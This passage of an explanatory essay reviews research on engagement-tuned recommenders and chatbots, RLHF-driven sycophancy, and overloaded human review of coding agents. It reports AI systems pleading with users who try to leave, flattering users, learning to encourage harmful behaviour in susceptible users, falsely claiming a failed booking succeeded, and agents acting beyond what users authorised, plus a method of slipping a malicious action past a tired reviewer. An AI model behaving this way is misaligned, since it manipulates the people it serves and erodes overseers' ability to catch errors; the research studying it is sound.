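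According to Luo and colleagues, the reminders gave the system evidence of interests it had underestimated. The reminders told people to stop watching, but the logs recorded that people watched a celebrity, and the recommender then changed the rest of the feed. Over the next eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of treated users' recommendations than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already saw before the campaign. Viewing of live-streams, which the boosted feed doesn't rank, did not increase.

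The randomised comparison leaves little doubt that the campaign increased viewing, but the reason is less certain. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign week, surprisingly little if the system had mainly discovered an interest in celebrities. Treated users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category, whether or not the category was popular with celebrity fans. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better recommendations within each category, but they can't completely rule out that the celebrities worked as advertising and made people fonder of the app.

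The sleep campaign also shows how hard it can be to tell a taste from an impulse. According to the researchers, the recommender found videos that people wanted and had not been getting. But the platform had launched the campaign because it considered so much late-night viewing unhealthy, and the researchers didn't measure whether users were glad they had stayed up.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports that alternative feed rankings reduced polarisation with no loss of engagement. Researchers used a browser extension that could reorder or replace posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. They assigned participants either to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankers, four of which aimed to reduce polarisation. If the result holds on a wider scale, much of the hostility in engagement-ranked feeds may come from how platforms choose to pursue engagement, and they could reduce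 it with little loss of engagement.

### What engagement gets right

People generally watch more of what they like, so engagement is some evidence of what they value. Even in the Twitter audit, users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall. Demand can also explain behaviour that critics blame on algorithms. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Milli and colleagues mention the common earlier theory that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos.

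A large experiment at Netflix supports the view that better engagement prediction can help people find things they enjoy. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, by Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees at the time, covers 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update the company made. The group that received updates watched 0.37% more hours and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. They also watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if the title was shorter) on the day they started them.

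The updates led Netflix to recommend the most popular titles less and moderately popular ones more, and the standard index of how concentrated recommendations were fell by 5.7%. This is some evidence against the fear that a recommender will make its audience uniform because a uniform audience is easier to serve. It isn't decisive, because the experiment measured what people watched, not whether their tastes had changed.

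The evidence on satisfaction is also mixed. People finished and liked more titles in total, but the share of titles they watched for half an hour fell slightly, as did the share they rated positively. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles they were less sure about, and conclude that the average title was of comparable quality. The ratings are only a partly independent check, because some updates changed how heavily training weighted plays, viewing time and ratings.

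Netflix uses engagement as a proxy for whether subscribers stay long term. Optimising for retention discourages some of the worst forms of clickbait, since subscribers who repeatedly feel cheated may cancel. But retention also depends on habits, and in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a longer horizon can reward a system for changing people. Optimising for retention could therefore reduce the exploitation of impulses while strengthening the incentive to change tastes.

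A platform can ask people whether a video was worth their time or let them click "Do not recommend", but Milli and colleagues point out that such responses are much rarer than data on clicks and viewing time. A ranker that learns from both kinds of data may therefore still depend mainly on engagement.

There is still little evidence that any deployed recommender changes users' tastes in order to serve them more easily. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Since then, the X experiment has shown a change in opinion, and the sleep campaign has shown a recommender learning from its users' reactions. Neither shows that a system changed people's preferences because doing so raised its score. Platforms could test for this by comparing rankers trained with and without information about long-term effects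 on users, but outside researchers rarely have the access to do this.

### Chatbots tuned for engagement

A chatbot can compete for attention as a feed does, and it can also respond directly when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) combines an audit of companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, with experiments on users. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that the bots used at least one manipulative tactic in more than 37% of conversations where users said they were about to leave. In response, users stayed longer and wrote more messages, and in the most extreme case engagement after the goodbye was 14 times as high.

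These tactics work within minutes, so they are better evidence that bots exploit impulses such as guilt or curiosity than that they change what people want. The figures also don't show why the bots behave this way. A company could train a bot on session length until it learned to plead with people, or instruct it to plead. A bot might also imitate the clinging characters in the fiction it was trained on. In any of these cases, a company that judged its bots by time spent in conversation would have little reason to remove the behaviour.

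## Approval in assistants trained on human preferences

Companion apps gain a few more minutes of attention when they plead with people to stay. An assistant that people consult for information or advice may gain more from approval than from attention, because its developers train it partly on people's judgements of its answers. If those judgements favour agreement, training can make the assistant sycophantic even though nobody asked for flattery.

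### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers train a reward model on raters' choices between two answers, then use it to train the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens to a bias at each step.

Developers usually fit the reward model so that differences in reward match how often raters choose one answer over another. In the common Bradley-Terry model, the chance that raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

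$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer agrees and another corrects the mistake. The agreeing answer's reward is higher by 1 if raters choose it 73% of the time, but by only 0.2 if they choose it 55% of the time.

RLHF then trains the assistant against these rewards. Let $b$ be the strength of optimization, which is the inverse of the penalty weight $\beta$ in the RLHF formula given earlier. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward:

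$$\pi_b(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{b\,r(y)}}{Z}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time, the odds of agreement are $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$. With a reward advantage of 1 and an optimization strength of 2, training multiplies those odds by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, which raises them to about 3.17, so the model agrees 76% of the time. If raters preferred agreement only 55% of the time, an optimization strength of 10 would have the same effect, so strong optimization can turn a slight bias among raters into a large one in the model.

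In general, sycophancy grows when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-reward answers that the starting model can give. If $p$ is the share of answers that agree with a mistaken user, the change in that share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{br}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average among the rest. This has the same form as the Price equation for a trait that spreads during training. It also explains why a model that rarely agrees with a mistake has some protection. If the model in the example had started at 1% instead of 30%, it would have ended at about 7%.

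Average rewards can mislead when optimization is strong. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 49 of every 50 agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other, which is unusually charming, has a reward of 4. If the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, optimization at a strength of 0.5 reduces that to 23%, but a strength of 2 raises it to 78%, almost entirely because of the charming answers. A developer who tried light optimization first would see sycophancy fall and might expect stronger optimization to reduce it further.

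Counting which kind of answer wins more comparisons can also mislead. For nine corrections out of ten, raters might prefer agreement 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth correction to agreement 99% of the time. The average reward would then slightly favour correction, and light optimization would make the model less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and for each they scored 64 generated answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and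 reduced it on the others.

Reward models favoured correcting the user over agreeing on most prompts, so optimizing against them need not make an assistant more sycophantic overall. But in the one case where Shapira and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF, it became more sycophantic. They measured rewards on answers that a model wrote under instructions to agree or correct, which may differ from what it would say without those instructions. They also assumed unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization in their mathematical analysis.

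### The first broad measurements

People suspected that raters were teaching assistants to flatter before this theory was proposed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by up to 27%. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Some assistants could identify the author of a famous poem but went along with a user who named the wrong poet.

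The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used the results to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward advantage of only 0.24, which would matter little without strong optimization.

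In a harder test using 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's mistake and couldn't look anything up, so some of their errors probably came from not knowing which answer was right rather than from liking flattery.

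Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the answer that the reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, reduced two of the forms of sycophancy they measured, while reinforcement learning increased some forms. The assistant was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggested that earlier training had contributed.

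### Learning which users to flatter

Paid raters usually judge answers to requests that contain no information about the raters. When users rate answers in their own conversations, however, the conversation can reveal what kind of person will give the rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn from this information. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, on its latest conversations, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users.

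In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most approved of sound advice, but a susceptible minority approved of encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users while advising the rest properly.

Training can teach a model to encourage susceptible users and give everyone else sound advice, because this earns the highest average rating. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give 1 point for encouragement and none for sound advice, while all other users do the reverse. A model that always gives sound advice averages 0.98, and one that always encourages averages 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers averages 1. Its gain of 0.02 over always giving sound advice would be easy to miss on a chart of user satisfaction,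 though it comes entirely from users the model is harming.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the behaviour. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of it.

In another setting, a chatbot tried to book a trip, but its booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers removed training conversations that another AI model considered harmful, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

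The researchers designed the susceptible users to approve of harmful advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. It does show that a simple training method led a small 2024 model to exploit this weakness, and the researchers saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models. They had less success with longer conversations, where training became unstable.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-4o

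Ratings from users contributed to the sycophancy of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

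In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, it wrote that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour more agreeable answers.

Giving a useful signal too much weight can make a model agree with users more often instead of correcting them. In an invented example, OpenAI's main reward signal scores a correction 1 point above agreement, while the signal from users' thumbs ratings scores agreement 2 points above a correction. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, the correction still leads by 0.4 points. At 50%, agreement leads by 0.5. With an optimization strength of 2, a model that starts by agreeing 30% of the time would end up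 agreeing 16% of the time at the lower weight and 54% at the higher one.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may also be more biased than paid ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is likely to share the prompt's mistake. Someone who asks about a false rumour they believe may sincerely prefer an answer that confirms it.

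OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test specifically for sycophancy, and its other tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. A standard sycophancy test might have caught the GPT-4o problem. The experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that such a test might miss flattery aimed at particular users, but the GPT-4o problem was much less subtle than that.

### What users approve of

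The thumbs signal would do less damage if people marked down answers that harmed them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they do, using conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The researchers used AI classifiers to find conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they might leave users with false beliefs or value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead users to act against their own values. In some conversations, for example, Claude wrote word-for-word romantic messages that users appeared to send with little or no change.

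Severe cases were rare: the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of each of the three types received a thumbs-up more often than average.

Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief with the assistant's help. They were well below average when users had acted on its suggestions in ways that conflicted with their values, and many of those users expressed regret. One cluster of users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me". Users seem to have given lower ratings for harm they had already noticed, but not for false beliefs they still held.

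These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. They may simply have liked getting the help they asked for. The researchers also tested a standard reward model on 360 artificial prompts, using it to choose among up to 32 answers. Choosing from more answers did not much change the rate of disempowering responses. The reward model apparently favored these responses less than raw user ratings did, but it didn't select against them either.

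Experiments give better evidence of how sycophancy affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. If people affirmed 40 of 100 such actions, the models would affirm about 60.

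In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, two of the experiments also compared opinions of the sycophantic model with opinions of a less agreeable one. Participants considered the sycophantic model's answers better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. If a company trained a model on these participants' ratings, it would reward the behaviour that made them less willing to repair a conflict.

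Some of the harm fell on people who had no chance to rate the answer. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. If a user forgets a friend's birthday and the model says the friend is overreacting, the user may like the advice, but the training data won't include the friend's opinion of it.

### Where in training sycophancy arises

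This evidence fits the idea that assistants flatter people because people approve of flattery, but it doesn't show that sycophancy begins with approval. Before developers train an assistant on preferences, it typically goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict text, and *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to imitate example answers.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. They distinguish how strongly a model favors an answer from how far a user's claim shifts the model away from it. Suppose a correct answer leads a wrong one by 3 units of log-odds, and a user's suggestion of the wrong answer reduces that lead by 2. The model still answers correctly, but the same suggestion would have changed its answer if the lead had started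 at 1. Later training increased these leads by a factor of about two to twenty, so the final models often changed their answers less in this test even when the suggestion shifted their log-odds just as much.

Every pretrained model already gave weight to a claim placed beside the question, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Developers may not want to remove this tendency entirely, since a professor's opinion is often good evidence.

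Backing down after a user objects had a different origin. Yao and colleagues let each model answer a question and then told it, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models they could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, an open model family, but in another family, OLMo 2, it increased at every stage.

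*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning establish much of models' sycophancy, and that preference training often has little or no effect on most of its benchmarks. It concludes that developers' choices of training data may matter more than human preferences. Its benchmarks come from earlier work by Perez and colleagues that, according to Yao and colleagues, measured agreement with opinions in the prompt. Yao and colleagues found that kind of deference in pretrained models, so the two papers conflict less than they first appear to.

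In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues find that sycophancy emerges in OLMo 3 during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Sycophancy increased less than half as much when the model was trained to imitate only the better answers, so the contrast within each pair seems to matter. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples most closely associated with sycophancy had little effect.

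These researchers also find that a sycophantic teacher model can pass on its sycophancy through neutral data. Preference training can therefore make a model more sycophantic even when nobody has rewarded flattery. Human approval may also influence a model through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI says the example answers it uses at that stage come from humans or existing models. If developers trained those models on human ratings, a new model may learn to imitate the kind of answers that won approval.

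People's preferences vary between datasets. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured whether raters chose the more agreeable of two answers. In the table, the gap is the percentage of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap over all comparisons | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
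|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right, which is reasonable. But Chatbot Arena visitors also strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. They were judging answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do when they rate a response thumbs up or down, although the datasets differ in too many other ways to tell whether that was the cause.

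Some sycophancy also depends on what a model learns about its user after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of about 7. A profile of somebody else had little effect. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of its users sometimes made sycophancy worse.

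The simplest version of the explanation, in which human ratings create sycophancy from nothing, therefore looks wrong. Shapira and colleagues' account doesn't depend on it, because in their model a reward can strengthen only behaviour that the starting model already shows. Approval can still determine whether an existing tendency grows. Training on a preference dataset like Community Alignment would reward endorsing bad behaviour much less than training on one like Chatbot Arena.

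### Warmth, agreement and who decides

People may also have good reasons to approve of some behaviour that researchers count as sycophantic. A person who has just lost a job may want sympathy more than a critique of their CV. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that users have complained about assistants that seemed cold as well as flattering ones, and distinguishes empathy from endorsement. An assistant can, for example, say that a family argument sounds painful and still suggest that the user's sister had a point.

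A training signal may not make that distinction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. An experiment by Bhattacharjee's group shows how this can happen when the grader is an AI model. They asked another model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

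The researchers then trained a small Llama model with 20 such sets of instructions, and with 20 matching sets that rewarded the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind and 36.9% with the second. They had deliberately chosen values likely to produce this effect, and with randomly chosen values the difference was sometimes reversed. Rewarding warmth therefore needn't produce much sycophancy, but a grader can easily treat disagreement as a lack of warmth.

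A final objection, raised in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models: The Missing Human-in-the-Loop* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), is that measurements of sycophancy leave out people. Much of the evidence does rely on AI models to decide what counts as sycophancy. GPT-4 labelled the comparisons in the 2023 study, and a language model played the users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The classifier that Anthropic's researchers used to test their reward model sometimes labelled identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

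Human checks reduce this problem but do not remove it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 examples, but three of the paper's authors supplied those labels. Nobody asked the users in the original conversations whether they felt misled or supported. The objection is therefore strongest against precise rates of sycophancy and comparisons between studies that define it differently.

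This objection has less force against the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which real participants reported how much they trusted the models and how willing they were to repair a conflict. The results show that people can approve of an answer that makes them behave worse towards somebody else. But participants answered soon after a conversation, so the results don't show whether anybody would keep trusting a flattering assistant after following its advice for a year.

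## How human review becomes overloaded

Some requests for human review hold up work until someone answers them, unlike a chatbot's request for a rating, which people can ignore. A coding agent may stop until a programmer responds to its request for permission, and a submitted paper has to wait for an editor's answer. Each answer takes time, and requests can arrive faster than anyone can consider them properly.

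Suppose a team receives 60 pieces of AI-written work a day and can check 40. Its backlog grows by 20 items a day, so after ten working days 200 items are waiting and a new one will wait five days. The team can avoid the backlog by checking a sample of 40 and approving the other 20 unread. It can also skim, spending eight minutes on each item instead of the twelve a proper check takes.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

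$$V \times L \le C,$$

where $V$ is the number of items, $L$ is the time a proper check of one item takes, and $C$ is the reviewers' available time. Beyond this limit, undetected errors can multiply without anyone noticing. Suppose one item in 20 contains a serious error and a proper check finds 80% of them. At 40 items a day, reviewers catch 1.6 errors on average and miss 0.4. At 60 items a day, with 20 passed unread, they still catch 1.6 but miss 1.4. The number missed has more than tripled, while the number caught, which is the one a manager sees, hasn't changed.

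Skimming can also lead to worse decisions. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. With less time, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, perhaps because a rejection needs a written justification. The patents they granted were also less likely to be valid.

If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once postpones overload by 2.6 years. Naito assumes such growth rates for illustration and hasn't estimated them from data.

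### Delays before the limit

A team can run into trouble below its capacity, because work arrives unevenly and some items take much longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory. If items arrive at random, the average wait before somebody starts on one is

$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot S,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of capacity in use, $S$ is the average time an item takes, and $c^2$ measures how much that time varies. For the team that can check 40 items a day at twelve minutes each, with $c^2 = 1$, the average wait is 36 minutes when 30 items arrive a day. It is 108 minutes at 36 items and almost eight working hours at 39. At 40 it has no limit.

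AI assistance can lengthen the queue even when it reduces the average work per task. In an invented example, a task takes exactly one hour by hand. With an AI draft it takes 18 minutes of checking, but one draft in 20 contains an unnoticed error that later takes ten hours to repair. The average falls to 48 minutes. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, the wait rises from 30 minutes to about two and a quarter hours, because other tasks queue up behind the rare long repair. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap between average work and waiting time the "variance wedge". When a team is close to its limit, the effect can reverse. If 97 tasks arrived every 100 hours, the same AI drafts would cut the wait from about 16 hours to under 12, because any saving in average time matters a lot when a team has almost no slack.

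They also find that congestion gives reviewers a good reason to check less. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on one draft delays everything behind it, so each check delays more drafts when the queue is longer. In their model, the best response is to pass more low- and medium-risk drafts unchecked and to spend less time even on the riskier ones. Scrutiny can therefore fall even when nobody is tired or careless. They don't test this theoretical result on real reviewers.

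### Many senders and one reader

Senders could relieve an overloaded reader by sending less, but each has little reason to. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, treats overload as the result of senders' strategic choices when messages cost so little to send that human receivers become the bottleneck. Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, compare a reader's attention to a common fishery, because each sender gains from its own message and doesn't account for the messages it crowds out.

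In their model, a reader receives $n$ messages and opens $\phi$ of them at random, since the envelope doesn't reveal what is inside. A sender who would gain $\pi$ from being read, and who pays $\gamma$ to send, goes ahead if

$$\frac{\phi}{n}\,\pi \ge \gamma.$$

Suppose the reader opens 20 messages and there are 100 possible senders. The sender with the most to gain from being read gains about a dollar, the next gains a cent less, and so on.

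| Cost of sending | Messages sent | Chance of being read | Average gain from a message that is read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 80 | 25% | 60 cents |
| 30 cents | 40 | 50% | 80 cents |
| 80 cents | 20 | 100% | 90 cents |

The reader does the same amount of work in every row. When sending is cheap, weaker messages take up more of the 20 places.

Readers may also respond by opening fewer messages. If the messages that bring senders little are also worth little to readers, a large number of them lowers the average value of opening a message. Anderson and de Palma show that, in that case, a small tax on sending leads to fewer messages sent and more of them read. Van Zandt finds that a tax on messages can benefit even the senders if they get the revenue back or know accurately enough which receivers would be interested.

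The comparison with junk mail fits coding agents only loosely. A developer who runs six agents is the person they interrupt, and so has a reason to limit the interruptions and can do it by changing how often the agents ask questions. Still, an agent's score may not include the delay that its question causes for the other five.

It fits better where the senders don't know one another, as in academic publishing. Naito cites an analysis of more than two million preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review) in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. In 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, citing a surge in submissions that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. In 2026,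 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

Peer reviewers, who are mostly unpaid, seem to be under similar pressure. According to Naito, an estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. About one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at two other computing conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. A reviewer who looked those references up would have found the problem, but reviewers may never have routinely checked references, so the invented ones don't prove that overload was the cause. The AI-generated reviews are more direct evidence that some reviewing is now done in name only.

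### A model of a tiring reviewer

These queueing models treat a reviewer's hundredth check of the day as no worse than the first. Turan drops that assumption in order to compare guards that escalate different shares of a coding agent's actions. If a reviewer has already handled $\ell$ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous one is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr).$$

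Here $C$ is the number of requests a reviewer can handle before getting tired. With $C = 25$, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to 0.5 after 50 requests and a floor of 0.2 after 65.

Turan applied this formula to 125 possible actions by a coding agent, such as installing a package or deleting files. Of these, 83 needed a person's approval or should never run. For the less obvious actions, an AI model estimated the risk. The guard escalated every action above a chosen risk threshold and allowed the rest. A dangerous action could get through if the guard didn't escalate it or the reviewer missed it.

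| Requests before fatigue ($C$) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions passing at that share | Dangerous actions passing if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With $C = 25$, the safest guard escalates 80 actions and allows 45 without review. Some of those 45 are dangerous, but escalating them would make the reviewer worse at catching the dangerous actions among the other 80. If the guard escalates every action, the reviewer handles almost half of the queue at the lowest level of reliability.

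An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious guard escalates 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and the malicious one gets through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalates 26% doesn't tire the reviewer until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions, but with 250, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time against this guard too.

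Turan assumed the reviewer's fatigue rather than measuring it. The conclusion that escalating everything is unsafe depends on that assumption, since a reviewer with a capacity of 125 would catch every dangerous action in the set. The formula also leaves out recovery, so breaks don't restore the reviewer's accuracy. But it overstates how accurate people are at the start, because it assumes a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes.

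Even the label "dangerous" is uncertain. Turan was the only person who labelled the 125 actions. When three AI personas judged the same set, the cautious one considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. A team would need data on its own reviewers to find its best rate of escalation.

### Testing reviewers with dangerous commands

The closest thing to such data comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and so gains if people can leave it running for longer. Anthropic reported the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts in the August 2026 post announcing that an automated check called auto mode would replace most of those prompts by default. It also reported that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

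The approval rate is almost useless for measuring how well people catch dangerous requests. A high rate need not mean that reviewers are careless, because most requests may be safe, as Anthropic says is likely. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. Real users approve 97%, which is less than either.

Measuring that requires planting a request that a reviewer ought to reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and told them they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected only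 six that it had allowed. A company that trained an agent on these testers' clicks would reward dangerous commands more than six times as often as it penalised them.

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's curve starts with a fresh reviewer who catches everything, but these testers missed about 83% while still fresh. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only about 12 of the 95 percentage points they missed late in a session. Shorter sessions alone would therefore not have fixed most of the failure.

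Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't report choosing the moment of the swap at random. Testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may have clicked quickly from the start, and would have missed more commands at any point in the session.

It's also uncertain how far the 13.6% applies to ordinary work. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully, or less carefully after months of harmless prompts. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands in large numbers, but it isn't good evidence of how often a particular team does so.

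Anthropic's evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Usually the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. The post describes switching to auto mode as "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully. Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do catch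 such actions when they pay attention.

### Why people stop reading prompts

People also stop reading requests partly because most of them are safe. According to Anthropic, developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. Reading 200 prompts for 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes. If nearly all of them are harmless, clicking through quickly can seem like a sensible use of time until a harmful one is approved, much as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

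Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. They may read plans more carefully than prompts, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Either way, a reviewer can influence much more of the work by judging a plan than by judging a single command.

Many people turn off some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that approves certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py`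 looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented one.

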